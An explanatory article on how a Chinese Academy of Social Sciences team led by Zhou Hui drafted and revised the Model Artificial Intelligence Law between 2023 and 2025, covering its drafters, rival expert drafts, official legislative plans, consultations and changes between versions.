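# How Zhou Hui's team drafted the Model Artificial Intelligence Law

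## What the Model AI Law is and why scholars wrote it

The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (人工智能示范法, shortened in English to MAIL) is a draft statute on artificial intelligence for China. A group of legal scholars and practitioners led by Zhou Hui, of the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), first published it in August 2023 and has since released three revisions. CASS is a state research academy and cannot make law, so the text is not binding. Trivium China's *An artificial artificial intelligence law* (2023), a briefing from the week of the first release, called it a "hypothetical draft" and warned that policymakers had not written it. In Chinese, such a text is called an expert draft (专家建议稿), a complete bill that scholars write and offer to lawmakers as reference material.

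The drafters wrote the model law in the form of a finished statute, down to a 45-day limit for the regulator to decide on a permit. Its central device is a negative list of AI products and services. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), an English text of version 1.0 published by a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, sets out the rules for the list in Articles 23 and 24. A national regulator would draw up the list and update it from time to time. Anyone would need a government permit before developing or offering a listed product or service. Providers of everything else would have a lighter duty, called filing, to register information with the regulator. In choosing what to list, the regulator would weigh the importance of AI to the economy and society against the harm that could follow if someone attacked, tampered with or illegally obtained the system. The draft does not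 contain the list itself, and the regulator that would write it, a National AI Office, is the drafters' own proposal.

Four versions have appeared so far.

| Version | Date | Chinese title |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15 August 2023 | 人工智能法（示范法）1.0 |
| 1.1 | 7 September 2023 | 人工智能示范法1.1 |
| 2.0 | 16 April 2024 | 人工智能示范法2.0 |
| 3.0 | 28 June 2025 | 人工智能示范法3.0 |

*Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, a survey of Chinese AI regulation by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, gives the first three dates. The fourth is the date of issue on the archive record of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues. Only the first date is in dispute. Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First "Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0"* puts the release on 16 August, but the survey's date, the 15th, is better supported. Trivium China, writing on Friday 18 August,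 placed the release "on Tuesday", which was the 15th, and the survey's five authors are all listed among the creators of version 3.0, so they were well placed to know.

### How an expert draft can reach lawmakers

Chinese lawmakers don't have to use an expert draft, or even read one. Lawmaking usually starts with a legislative plan, the yearly list of bills that the State Council (China's cabinet) or the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC, which legislates between the congress's annual sessions) intends to work on. A bill's inclusion in the State Council's plan doesn't mean ministries will finish it that year, since many items are at an early stage, as Trivium China's *State Council's 2025 legislative agenda focuses on taxes and economic security* (2025) pointed out.

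Still, a named subject gives scholars a reason to write. In his introduction to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a set of commentaries on version 1.0, Graham Webster explained that one or more groups of scholars may then produce a full proposal. Some of these proposals feed directly into official work and visibly influence the draft that the legislature publishes for comment, while others are never taken up.

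The official drafting body comes in between. *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), the circular containing the State Council's legislative plan for 2025, assigns each bill to a drafter in an appendix. The National Intellectual Property Administration, for instance, was assigned the revision of the Trademark Law. The drafter has to research the subject, consult widely and reach agreement with other departments whose powers the bill affects. It then sends its text to the Ministry of Justice, which may return it for more work or mediate between departments that disagree. The State Council then submits the bill to the NPCSC. Committees of the legislature can also draft important bills themselves.

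Scholars' clauses and their analysis of problems can enter the drafting at any of these offices, and the official drafters decide what to use. In its 2026 legislative work plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), the NPCSC committed to keeping in contact with research institutes and promoting the use of their results, but the commitment is general and not tied to any particular draft.

### The personal information draft of 2005

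CASS scholars had drafted legislation before, as Zhou Hanhua recounted in an interview, DigiChina's *Top Scholar Zhou Hanhua Illuminates 15+ Years of History* (2021). Zhou Hanhua is a different scholar from Zhou Hui and was a vice president of the same Institute of Law in 2021. In 2003 the State Council Informatization Office, a cabinet office set up to promote the use of information technology, commissioned a CASS team to work on the protection of personal information. The team studied foreign laws and Chinese conditions, finished an expert draft in 2005 and published its research in three volumes in 2006.

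The work then stalled, for two reasons that Zhou Hanhua gave. First, a government reorganisation in 2008 moved the task from the Informatization Office to a bureau inside a ministry, where it had less backing. Second, before about 2010 cloud computing and big data were too new to have caused the intrusions on privacy that later made a law seem urgent. Meanwhile, lawmakers dealt with the subject piecemeal, through an amendment to the criminal law in 2009, a decision of the NPCSC in 2012 and changes to consumer law in 2013.

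The NPCSC finally adopted the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021. The law's main drafters were the general office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and the NPCSC's Legislative Affairs Commission, according to *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, an entry in NPC Observer's tracker of Chinese legislation. Webster wrote in DigiChina's forum that by the time the drafters took up the subject, technology and law had changed so much that the 2005 draft was no longer suitable, and that little of its content is visible in the statute.

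Wang and colleagues read the same history more hopefully. They cite the Zhou Hanhua interview as evidence that experts have substantially shaped Chinese legislation, though they have some stake in that claim because they contributed to an expert draft themselves. Zhou's account partly supports them. He took part in both rounds and said that expert teams continued to play an important role in the second. But any influence he had on the 2021 law seems to have come from taking part in the second round, since so little of the earlier text survived.

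The 2005 team had an official client and a finished bill, but the bill still became obsolete during sixteen years of delay. The Model AI Law could also become outdated, though Zhou Hui's group has at least guarded against this. The explanation issued with version 1.0 already announced a version 2.0, and Wang and colleagues describe the numbered versions as a way to keep pace with the technology.

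### A research project that became a bill

The Model AI Law came out of a project with a narrower subject. Version 1.0 appeared under the name of a research group in a CASS line of research on "major national conditions". Judging by the group's title in DigiChina's translation, its job was to survey China's progress in building ethics review and regulation for AI, which didn't in itself require drafting a law.

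An AI law joined the official agenda on 6 June 2023, when the State Council included one in its legislative plan. Ten weeks later the group released a bill of seven chapters. It worked quickly, presumably drawing some of its thinking from the ethics study. China's rules on generative AI took effect the day the bill was released, so the scholars were writing for a government that had just shown it could regulate quickly with narrower rules.

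Zhou Hui chaired the project. According to DigiChina's forum, he was then deputy director of the Cyber and Information Law Research Office at CASS. A later journal roundtable he took part in (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, in *人工智能法*) gives his affiliation only as CASS. The archive record of version 3.0 lists him first among thirty creators but gives no title for him.

The public evidence suggests that no state body asked for the bill. The heading of version 1.0 names the CASS project and the research group but no outside client. Webster's introduction to the forum is stronger evidence, because it describes the government request behind the 2005 draft but says only that the AI bill's drafters meant it as a reference for legislative work. The closest thing to an official link comes from the regulatory news service MLex, whose report on version 2.0, *Chinese experts suggest negative list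 system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), counted government advisers on AI legislation among the drafters. Advisers can take a text to a ministry and tell their co-authors what the ministry would never accept, but their involvement doesn't amount to a commission. Still, documents like these wouldn't show a private request that nobody announced.

By 2024 the group was also writing for a second audience. According to its archive description, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) aims to contribute to global and comparative discussion by explaining key terms and differences between institutions, and to offer a possible roadmap for compliance with AI rules. These aims don't depend on whether the NPCSC ever passes an AI law, which may help explain why the group carried on as the official timetable slipped.

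### The official plans from 2023 to 2026

Wang and colleagues report that the State Council's 2023 and 2024 plans both listed a draft Artificial Intelligence Law among the bills meant for the NPCSC. The NPCSC's own 2024 plan listed only "projects" on the healthy development of AI, in the category for preparatory work. In August 2024 the Ministry of Science and Technology confirmed that the draft law was on the State Council's agenda.

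In 2025 the law lost its name. The State Council's plan for that year has sixteen bills to submit to the NPCSC and another twenty-five in preparation, and an AI law is in neither group. What remains is a single sentence, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, about advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI. The appendix gives the job to no ministry. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) concluded that the law had not moved up the priority ladder, which puts it gently, since a titled bill had given way to an unassigned task. (The published plan carries a note that the text is abridged, so some detail may be missing.)

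The NPCSC's *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025) kept AI in the preparatory category, where it had been the year before. The other two categories covered fourteen bills already under deliberation and twenty-three due for a first reading. AI shared a clause with fiscal and tax reform and unlawful conduct online. For projects in the preparatory category, the "relevant parties" were to do the research and drafting, and the NPCSC would schedule a reading if circumstances allowed.

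On 17 June 2025, the newspaper Legal Daily reported on its front page that several delegates to the National People's Congress had proposed an AI law (Geopolitechs, *China's AI Law*, 2025). Zhou Hui's group issued version 3.0 of the Model AI Law eleven days later.

The tone changed in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported the remarks after the annual session of the congress. The State Council and the NPCSC both published their plans on 11 May. The State Council now called for faster progress on "comprehensive legislation" (综合性立法) for the healthy development of AI. It also called for quicker work on rules for elements common to AI systems, such as data, computing power and algorithms, and for the main settings in which people use them. A vice minister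 of justice, Wu Zeng, used a slightly more cautious phrase at a press conference that month. Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026) reported that the ministry's task was to "study and advance" the comprehensive legislation more quickly.

"Comprehensive legislation" is a broader term than "Artificial Intelligence Law" and leaves open whether the result will be one statute. The NPCSC left AI in the preparatory category for 2026, in almost the same words. AI has now been in that category for three consecutive years, while bills on medical security, Antarctic activities and state-owned assets, which were also there in 2025, had reached deliberation by the time of the 2026 plan.

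### Sectoral rules first, or one law now

Zhi Zhenfeng, a research fellow at Zhou Hui's own institute, defended the slow pace in a Legal Daily interview of 3 July 2026, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*. He said China should regulate AI field by field, address concrete problems as they arise, and pass a unified law once conditions are ripe. He thinks the narrow rules made so far have worked. He also argued that industries use AI so differently that separate rules can fit each of them, while a general law that tried to cover everything would contain only empty principles. In the meantime, he said, court cases and local experiments would provide the experience lawmakers need to write a national statute. Zhi gave no date for when conditions would be ripe, but said it depends on how well lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry applies it, and how existing rules and supervision operate.

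Two years earlier, by contrast, the journal editors introducing the roundtable by Yang and colleagues wrote that faster AI legislation had become the mainstream academic view, though scholars still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules. Views also differ within Zhi's institute, where Wang Yi, an editor, called for a dedicated AI law in the same year as Zhi's interview. Wang (2026) argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* that rules scattered across many statutes leave some matters unregulated and others regulated twice, and that a single law built around public trust would give these rules a common purpose.

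Zhi did not mention the Model AI Law, but his objection to general statutes applies to one part of it, the negative list. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the organisation behind the English translation, remarked in DigiChina's forum that version 1.0 is unclear about how regulators would draw up this list. Most of the bill's practical effect depends on the list, and drawing it up would require the knowledge of particular industries that Zhi wants lawmakers to gather first. Zhi's views are closer to the bill on filing. He wants to move the filing of algorithms from departmental rules to a higher rank of law within three to five years, and a statute like the Model AI Law would do that as soon as it passed.

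## The drafting team and its partner institutions

Versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the Model AI Law appeared under the name of a CASS research group. For version 2.0, press reports give the number of institutions involved, and for version 3.0 there is a list of thirty people. Because these records differ, it is hard to say how many people joined or left the team between 2023 and 2025.

### Versions 1.0 and 1.1

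Only two drafters of version 1.0 are named in DigiChina's forum, Zhou Hui and Wang Jun, although Graham Webster and Jason Zhou both drew on the drafters' own explanation of the bill. The writer Johanna Costigan identified Wang as an author.

Costigan cited Wang's view that consumers' distrust was holding back the AI industry and that "clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment". Costigan didn't name Wang's employer, though she described the bill as the work of researchers. A Wang Jun is also on the list for version 3.0. The name is common, but if this is the same person, she and Zhou Hui are the only people with a documented part in both the first and third versions.

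The five people named on DigiChina's English text of version 1.0 worked on the translation. Kwan Yee Ng and Jason Zhou edited it, and Ben Murphy, Rogier Creemers and Hunter Dorwart contributed. None of them is on the list for version 3.0, and Jason Zhou and Dorwart both reviewed the bill in the forum as outsiders.

*Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), a notice from the American law firm Akin Gump, attributes version 1.1 to the same CASS research team.

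### Version 2.0

By April 2024 the project had spread well beyond CASS. MLex reported that the drafters of version 2.0 came from twenty leading academies and universities and one company.

The government advisers mentioned in MLex's report were most likely scholars whom the government consults, rather than officials, since the report places them at the academies and universities. Nobody has publicly matched the description to particular drafters.

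The company is also hard to identify. It may be Dreamsmart, a technology company whose data protection officer shares a name with someone on the version 3.0 list. But that list is from the following year, and most people on it have no confirmed employer, so MLex could just as well have counted another company.

Some institutions took part in the public release but did not necessarily help with the drafting. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024), citing the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, listed CASS, the Internet Society of China, Tsinghua University, Tongji University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University among the hosts of the launch conference. The evidence of involvement in drafting is stronger for Tongji than for most of the others, because a member of its law school is later named among the creators of version 3.0. Hosting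 is the only documented role for the Internet Society of China.

### Version 3.0

The archive record of version 3.0, by Zhou and colleagues, has the fullest list of credits but doesn't include employers. The names after Zhou Hui's are in alphabetical order by surname, except for a small slip at the end, so their order doesn't indicate how much each person did.

The heading "creators" above the names is also imprecise. The record is for a multilingual edition and its attached file is in English, so some of the thirty people listed may have translated or checked the text without drafting any of it.

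Affiliations for five of the thirty come from matching their names with those in the byline of the survey by Wang and colleagues. Wang Wei and Wang Xiang are common names, so one match would prove little, but all five names are much less likely to match by coincidence, especially since the survey discusses the Model AI Law at length. Including Zhou Hui, the employers of six people are reasonably certain.

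| Creator of version 3.0 | Post | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou Hui | Deputy director of a research office (in 2023) | CASS |
| Wang Wei (Wayne Wei Wang) | Doctoral candidate in law | University of Hong Kong |
| Zhu Yue | Assistant professor of law | Tongji University |
| Di Xingsi | Assistant professor of law | Guangzhou University |
| Wang Xiang | Not stated | National Information Center, and a trade standards laboratory of the customs administration |
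| Zhu Lingfeng | Data protection officer | Dreamsmart |

The survey's web references were last checked in November 2024, between versions 2.0 and 3.0, so some of the affiliations it gives may be out of date. Wang Wei also held fellowships at a university in Guangdong and a law school in Rio de Janeiro, and Zhu Yue was also a fellow of a Shanghai centre on AI and society. Counting second affiliations like these can inflate the number of institutions, and MLex's figure of twenty for the previous version may include some.

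The six also cannot be treated as representative of the whole group, because five of them knew each other well enough to write a paper together. The record gives the names only in Latin letters, and a name like Zhang Yan or Wang Lei could belong to any of many people. It is unclear how the other twenty-four divide between CASS, universities, state bodies, companies and the media.

Legal Daily reported that Version 3.0 came out on 29 March 2025, at a forum on AI and the rule of law. The China Law Society's research society for cyber and information law organised the forum, but the report does not identify the society as an author. The archive record gives a later date, 28 June, which seems to be the date of the multilingual edition. Version 3.0 was already out when Legal Daily put delegates' proposals for an AI law on its front page that June.

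### Who wrote which part

Neither the heading of version 1.0 nor the archive record of version 3.0 lists who worked on which chapters or subjects. Global Times reported in 2024 that English, French and Spanish versions of 2.0 would follow, but did not name the translators.

Version 1.0 has some traces of how the drafters put it together. In the Chinese original, which DigiChina printed below its translation, several cross-references are wrong. Article 63 sets the penalty for developing AI without a permit in breach of Article 32, but the ban on working without a permit is in Article 24, and Article 32 is about asking the regulator for clarification. Article 64 cites Article 42 for the duty to cancel a filing, which is actually in Article 49. The general penalty clause, Article 61, covers Articles 34 to 51, which leaves out the first of the duties on developers and providers, in Article 33,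 and includes an article on the regulator's own responsibilities. Article 38 twice requires providers to keep their risk records for at least three years, the second time in a paragraph about developers.

One would expect mistakes like these if several people had written chapters separately and someone had combined them late, or if one person had reordered the articles without updating the numbers. The errors don't show which happened, but no one seems to have checked the whole bill before its release, which fits how quickly the group worked.

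### Who wrote the other expert drafts

A separate group took the opposite approach to credits in March 2024. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, wrote the text known as the 2024 Scholars' Draft, and its English translation opens with the name, rank and institution of each of the seven drafters:

- Zhang Linghan, professor, China University of Political Science and Law
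- Yang Jianjun, professor, Northwest University of Political Science and Law
- Zheng Zhifeng, professor, Southwest University of Political Science and Law
- Zhao Jingwu, associate professor, Beihang University
- Han Xuzhi, associate professor, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Xu Xiaoben, associate professor, Zhongnan University of Economics and Law
- Cheng Ying, senior engineer, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy

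No two of them share an employer, and none works for a company, so the group included no one from a business that the law would regulate. According to Global Times, all the institutions' representatives had taken part in legislative work before, and Zhang Linghan was one of only two Chinese members of the United Nations' advisory body on AI. The group therefore had links to government through its members' past work, as well as through Cheng's employer.

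How the seven divided the work isn't stated either, though their interviews with Global Times may reflect their specialities. Zhao spoke about digital literacy and insurance for AI, Cheng about how the draft differs from the European Union's AI Act, and Xu about foreign companies.

Zhou Hui and six of the other team's seven members, all except Xu, contributed to the 2024 journal roundtable by Yang and colleagues. But none of the seven is listed among the thirty creators of version 3.0. China's specialists in AI law had evidently formed two drafting groups that discussed the subject together but wrote separately. Global Times described this as normal, saying that scholars usually offer two or three drafts before an important law passes.

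A later expert draft, known as the Zhejiang University version, came out under institutional names alone, much as CASS credited its first version. The Chinese business news outlet Caixin covered version 1.0 in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (October 2026). Four bodies issued it jointly: the university's Guanghua Law School, its institute for digital rule of law, its institute for legislative research, and a Zhejiang institute for legislative research whose name doesn't include the university's. At least three of the four belong to one university, a much narrower base than the twenty-one institutions behind version 2.0 of the Model AI Law.

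### Company employees and government advisers

Zhou Hui's team is thus the only one of the three with a company among its known contributors. A practical reason to include one is that a data protection officer knows what compliance duties cost and which of them repeat work the company already does. Version 1.0, for example, would require providers outside the negative list to file within ten working days of launching a service, and all providers to carry out an audit at least every two years. Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, warned in DigiChina's forum that overlapping filings and security assessments would make compliance harder for companies that operate internationally.

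Companies can pass on this knowledge without joining the drafting team. Scholars told Caixin that the Zhejiang draft responds to businesses' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small and medium-sized firms. A company employee on the team can also comment on wording while it is still changing. But they have more reason than an academic to want light duties, since their employer may have to carry them out.

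The commentator Mingli Shi argued in DigiChina's forum that the proposed National AI Office would need explicit powers of investigation and enforcement, along with limits on the agencies that already have a stake in AI. Without these, she thought, AI would end up like privacy, where the cyberspace regulator is supposed to coordinate but several ministries still share supervision. People with government ties who know what ministries will accept can help address this weakness. They may also hesitate to propose something a ministry would dislike, although the team did propose a new regulator in its first version.

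None of the forum's contributors objected to the drafters' ties to business or government. Costigan came closest to discussing them. She criticised American warnings about AI for their conspicuous industry support and thought the CASS bill avoided similar hypocrisy, probably because researchers had written a complete law. But she wrote this in August 2023, before MLex reported that a company had taken part.

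There is also some evidence that people on the list don't simply promote the bill. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe the Model AI Law as centralised and precautionary, and credit the rival Scholars' Draft with a flexible, tiered system that encourages innovation. They recommend flexibility and legislation in phases. Zhu Lingfeng of Dreamsmart and Wang Xiang of the National Information Center both co-wrote the survey, so the contributors with known company and state employers have publicly favoured an approach closer to the other team's. This could reflect their employers' interests or their own judgement as lawyers and specialists. The Scholars' Draft lists each drafter's employer on its first page, so readers can take it into account, whereas the archive record of version 3.0 gives only names.

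## Seminars, consultations and public releases

Zhou Hui's team published every version of the Model AI Law, but left few records of how it gathered comments between versions. Dates and hosts are known for the launches of versions 2.0 and 3.0, a set of journal essays and a university lecture. The main evidence for the discussions that led to version 2.0 is one sentence by Zhou.

### Online release in 2023

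Version 1.0 came out online. DigiChina's translators worked from a post on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app. A web archive had saved a copy from another Chinese website by 22 August 2023, a week after the release.

The drafters published an explanation with the bill. Graham Webster and Jason Zhou used this explanation in DigiChina's forum. Drawing on it, Jason Zhou wrote that the negative list was meant to balance safety and development while keeping safety as the bottom line. Neither mentioned a request for comments. The explanation may still have included one, but this cannot be checked in the English edition, which contains only the bill.

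DigiChina published its forum on 23 August, eight days after the release, alongside the translation that Concordia AI had organised. Some of the translators' choices affected how foreigners would read the bill. The Chinese word 安全, for example, means both "safety" and "security". The translators used "security" for data protection, cybersecurity and social stability, "safety" where the meaning was closer to how AI researchers abroad use the word, and "safety/security" where both seemed intended.

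DigiChina, not the drafters, invited the five commentators who wrote about the bill for the forum. Their topics ranged from the vagueness of the negative list to the treatment of open-source models.

Version 1.1 followed on 7 September, about three weeks after 1.0. Akin Gump's notice described the draft as support for legislative work and said further revisions were expected, but mentioned no launch event. Three weeks would have been enough time to collect reactions from colleagues and correct mistakes, but very short for an organised consultation.

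### What Zhou said about the discussions before version 2.0

The team then took seven months to produce version 2.0. In his contribution to the roundtable by Yang and colleagues, Zhou wrote that the draft had reached this version after repeated discussion among "all sectors of society" (社会各界), and as AI governance progressed. He gave no dates, hosts or participants. The Chinese phrase is a stock expression that could describe a wide consultation or a handful of academic seminars.

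The drafters must have discussed the text among themselves, because by then they came from twenty-one institutions and had to agree on it, but that doesn't show that they consulted outsiders. Neither Global Times' report on the launch of 2.0 nor Legal Daily's on 3.0 mentions a closed seminar or a meeting with companies, though short news reports could easily have left such meetings out.

Zhou wrote that the drafting group wanted to avoid unclear standards for grading risks because these would make it harder for companies to plan and would raise their compliance costs. He didn't say whether the group had learned this from companies it consulted, from the company among its own contributors, or from published work.

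In the same roundtable, Cheng Ying, one of the drafters of the rival 2024 Scholars' Draft, was more open about her sources, citing surveys and complaints from companies. She wrote that firms had trouble working out how assessments of large models relate to research ethics reviews, and that small and medium-sized firms generally knew little about the existing rules. The surveys also found that Chinese developers mostly trained large models on open-source datasets from abroad. She didn't say who had carried out the surveys or how many companies had answered, so her account can't be checked either.

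### The launch conference of April 2024

The team presented version 2.0 on 16 April 2024 at a conference on AI governance and innovation. CASS hosted it with the Internet Society of China and several universities. According to Global Times, the main additions concerned open-source AI and intellectual property. The new provisions covered the use of training data and personal information during development, protection for AI output, and how to identify infringement.

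The report includes one outside reaction to the draft, from Liu Gang, the chief economist of a Chinese research institute on AI strategy. He thought the new version set clearer legal boundaries for AI businesses, which would make compliance easier. He also welcomed its proposals for open-source communities and raised no criticism. It isn't clear whether he attended the conference, and the report doesn't say who spoke there, how many people came or whether anyone objected to the draft.

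No official text was public at the time of the launch, as Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) pointed out on the day of the conference. Anyone who wanted to discuss the wording of a Chinese AI law had to use a scholars' draft.

### Exchanges with the authors of the Scholars' Draft

Ten days after the conference, the University of Hong Kong held an online discussion of the European Union's AI Act and China's own plans for legislation. Zhang Linghan, a drafter of the 2024 Scholars' Draft, convened it with Angela Huyue Zhang, then director of the university's Philip K. H. Wong Centre for Chinese Law. The centre's announcement, *Will the EU's AI Act Have a 'Brussels Effect' on China?* (2024), said that Chinese scholars who had proposed AI laws were "actively seeking feedback from policymakers and industry experts across China".

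This statement about seeking comments is much clearer than anything Zhou wrote, but it probably wasn't about his draft. The English announcement refers to "model AI laws" in the plural, while the Chinese version refers to a single draft that scholars had released around the time the European Parliament adopted its Act in March, which fits the Scholars' Draft. Zhou was not on the panel, but Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua, was. When Shen wanted a Chinese rule on open-source models to compare with the European one, he chose the one in the Scholars' Draft, although Tsinghua had just co-hosted the launch of Zhou's draft.

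The event drew nearly 6,000 online viewers on four platforms but was of limited use as a consultation. The European speakers were Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations on the Act, and Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt an der Oder. In the published highlights, they talked almost entirely about their own law and did not comment on the articles of any Chinese draft.

Zhou and the other team appeared together in print the following month, in the social sciences journal of Beihang University in Beijing. The journal's editors had invited specialists to discuss how an AI law should be built, and published seven short signed essays over thirteen pages. The editors described the result as an exchange of views, though none of the contributors replied to one another.

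Zhou presented version 2.0 in his essay. He went through its six chapters and listed six innovations, including a designated AI regulator, the negative list, and rules to support open-source development. He also described tax credits for companies that invest in AI safety.

The essays show some clear disagreements between the two teams, even though the writers didn't address each other directly:

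- **Grading risks.** Zhang Linghan described a system in which the regulator would sort AI into grades and keep adjusting them as the technology changed. Zhou's group preferred a permit list, with filing for services off the list once they had enough users, because it worried about unclear grades.
- **Research.** Han Xuzhi argued that the law should leave out pure scientific research, since university laboratories would otherwise have to carry out risk assessments. Zhou's draft would require a permit for research and development on the negative list.

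Zheng Zhifeng was the only member of the other team to compare the two drafts by name. He noted that both organise their measures for promoting AI around algorithms, computing power and data. He also said that his own team's draft covered nine specific uses of AI, such as medicine and self-driving cars. He thought a general law could usefully address such uses to guide later rules.

The journal received the manuscript on 8 May 2024, three weeks after the launch of version 2.0, so the essays could only have influenced a later version.

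### The Nanchang lecture

Zhou gave a lecture on AI legislation at Nanchang University's law school on 7 December 2024. Zhang Endian, a deputy dean, chaired it, and more than forty teachers and students attended, according to Nanchang University Law School's *中国社会科学院法学院周辉副教授莅临南昌大学法学院* (2024). Zhou began with the state of the industry, saying that the United States was ahead, with China close behind, and that the main difference between them was in capital and finance. He then described how other countries govern AI and set out seven innovations for legislation.

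The school's notice doesn't name the Model AI Law, but it mentions a designated regulator, a negative list for permits and support for open source. Zhou's list in the Beihang journal also includes all three, so he was evidently presenting ideas from the draft.

The notice records one subject that students asked about, the ethics of AI. Zhou answered that leading companies had too little practical guidance, and that ethical governance was so abstract and dependent on individual cases that it was difficult to review AI for particular settings. He also thought the experts were not representative or neutral enough. For these reasons he wanted to move towards governance by rules. The CASS project that had produced version 1.0 was on a similar subject, ethics review. His answer is one of the few records of Zhou explaining his views to an audience, but the students were asking him to explain the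 field, and the notice records no suggestions for the bill.

### Version 3.0 and the search for a later one

Version 3.0 was released on 29 March 2025 at a forum on AI and the rule of law. Legal Daily highlighted two new features: ethical governance throughout the life of an AI system, and a mechanism for evaluating and adjusting policy as conditions change. The newspaper praised the draft for keeping up with technology and the market, but reported no discussion of it at the forum. The rest of the article, a feature on using AI for good, quoted two legal scholars and a lawyer. None of them commented on the draft, and the newspaper didn't say whether they had attended the forum.

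Version 3.0 appears to be the latest. The Cyber and Information Law Society of the China Law Society, which had organised the 2025 forum, held another conference on 25 July 2026 at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. Its English agenda, *2026 Conference on Global AI Governance* (2026), begins with a "launch event" and keynote speeches. The session's title doesn't identify what the society launched, but it could have been a new version of the model law.

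### Editions for foreign readers

The team relied on outsiders to translate version 1.0. With version 2.0, it began publishing its own multilingual editions on Zenodo, an open research archive. According to Global Times, the planned translations were meant to strengthen international cooperation and let China learn from other countries' experience.

The archive record of *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* is dated 16 April 2024, the day of the launch conference. Global Times still described the translations as a future task that evening, so the date is probably that of the Chinese text. The record's French and Spanish titles show that the team was preparing for readers of those languages, but not that full translations were ready.

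The multilingual edition of version 3.0, by Zhou and colleagues, came out three months after the Chinese release. Its description mistakenly calls 3.0 the "second iteration" of the law, apparently because someone reused the description of version 2.0. It invites "comparative reflection" on regulation but gives no instructions for sending comments to the team.

Some members also introduced the draft to foreign readers in their own academic work. For instance, the English-language survey by Wang and colleagues can reach scholars who would not search an archive for a Chinese bill.

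### Public comment on official bills

An official bill can go through a more formal process, in which the National People's Congress publishes a draft for public comment. Everyone comments on the same official text, and the body that asks for comments has the power to change the bill.

In July 2026, the cities of Xiamen and Hangzhou were seeking public comment on draft regulations to promote the AI industry, and Wuhan released draft measures to support AI agents and smart devices, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. The national AI law was still in research and drafting, Legal Daily reported earlier that month, and the newsletter reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the central government's planning agency, was calling for faster work on it.

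Zhou's team didn't have to run a consultation of this kind because its text was only a proposal. The archive records of versions 2.0 and 3.0 contain no open call for comments, collected comments or replies, and the news reports on the two launches don't mention any. Readers could write to the drafters or publish a critique, but they had no deadline and no assurance of a reply.

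## How the text changed between versions, and what part feedback played

Zhou Hui's team do not credit any change to a particular comment in their published accounts of the Model AI Law. Zhou wrote in general terms that version 2.0 followed repeated discussion. He gave policy reasons for several provisions but didn't say who had asked for those provisions. Some changes match criticisms or proposals that others had already published. The closest matches are the rules on open-source models in version 2.0 and the limit on liability for generative AI in version 3.0.

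The strongest evidence that feedback caused a change would be a statement by the drafters that a comment prompted it. An earlier published comment that asked for something similar would be weaker evidence. Some changes may have no known source outside the team.

A match between a reviewer's comment and a later change doesn't prove that the comment led to the change. The team had promised a version 2.0 before anyone reviewed 1.0, other Chinese scholars were working on the same problems, and foreign laws already contained solutions. A match is stronger evidence when the reviewer asked for something unusual, or when the new provision follows the comment in detail.

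### Version 1.1 and the wrong cross-references

Little is known about what the team changed in the three weeks between versions 1.0 and 1.1. Akin Gump reported that 1.1 updated the August text and dealt with safety, the distribution of responsibilities, AI governance and legal liability, but version 1.0 already covered all of these, so the summary doesn't identify any specific edit. Later accounts mostly skip 1.1. Zhou's essay in the roundtable by Yang and colleagues goes straight from 1.0 to 2.0, and Wang and colleagues give the date of 1.1 but compare only 1.0 with 2.0. Judging by its number, 1.1 was probably a light revision, though some changes credited to 2.0 may have first appeared in it.

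The wrong cross-references in version 1.0 were obvious errors to correct, and they would have mattered in a real statute. Article 63, for example, sets a fine of up to 4% of the previous year's revenue, but it cites an article that puts a duty only on the regulator, so a company couldn't breach it. A court could probably work out what the drafters meant, since Article 63 also describes the offence in words.

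Article 63 cites an article number that is eight too high, Article 64 cites one that is seven too low, and the range in Article 61 seems to be one too high at both ends. Adding or deleting articles at one point in the bill can't explain all three. Unless some are typos, the drafters probably moved articles in both directions after writing the penalties.

Article 63 of the Chinese original in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) contains another sign of haste. It refers to "these provisions" (本规定), a term ministries use for their own rules, where the rest of the bill has "this law" (本法). Someone may have adapted the clause from a ministry's rule and missed the phrase. Neither error appears in the English translation, which corrects the phrase and leaves out the paragraph of Article 64 with the wrong number.

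Neither Akin Gump's notice on 1.1 nor Zhou's essay on 2.0 mentions corrections to these references, so the errors may have survived. The additions to 2.0 would have changed many article numbers anyway, so the team would have had to check every reference again.

### What version 2.0 changed

Zhou's essay is the fullest account of version 2.0 by one of its drafters. He often wrote about what an AI law "should" or "may" include without quoting its articles, so the right-hand column below gives his description of the rules rather than their wording.

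| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0, as Zhou described it |
|---|---|---|
| Support for open source | The state encourages platforms and communities (Article 16) | Also projects, foundations, compliance guidance and government purchasing |
| Liability for free open-source AI | No special rule | Reduced or waived under certain conditions |
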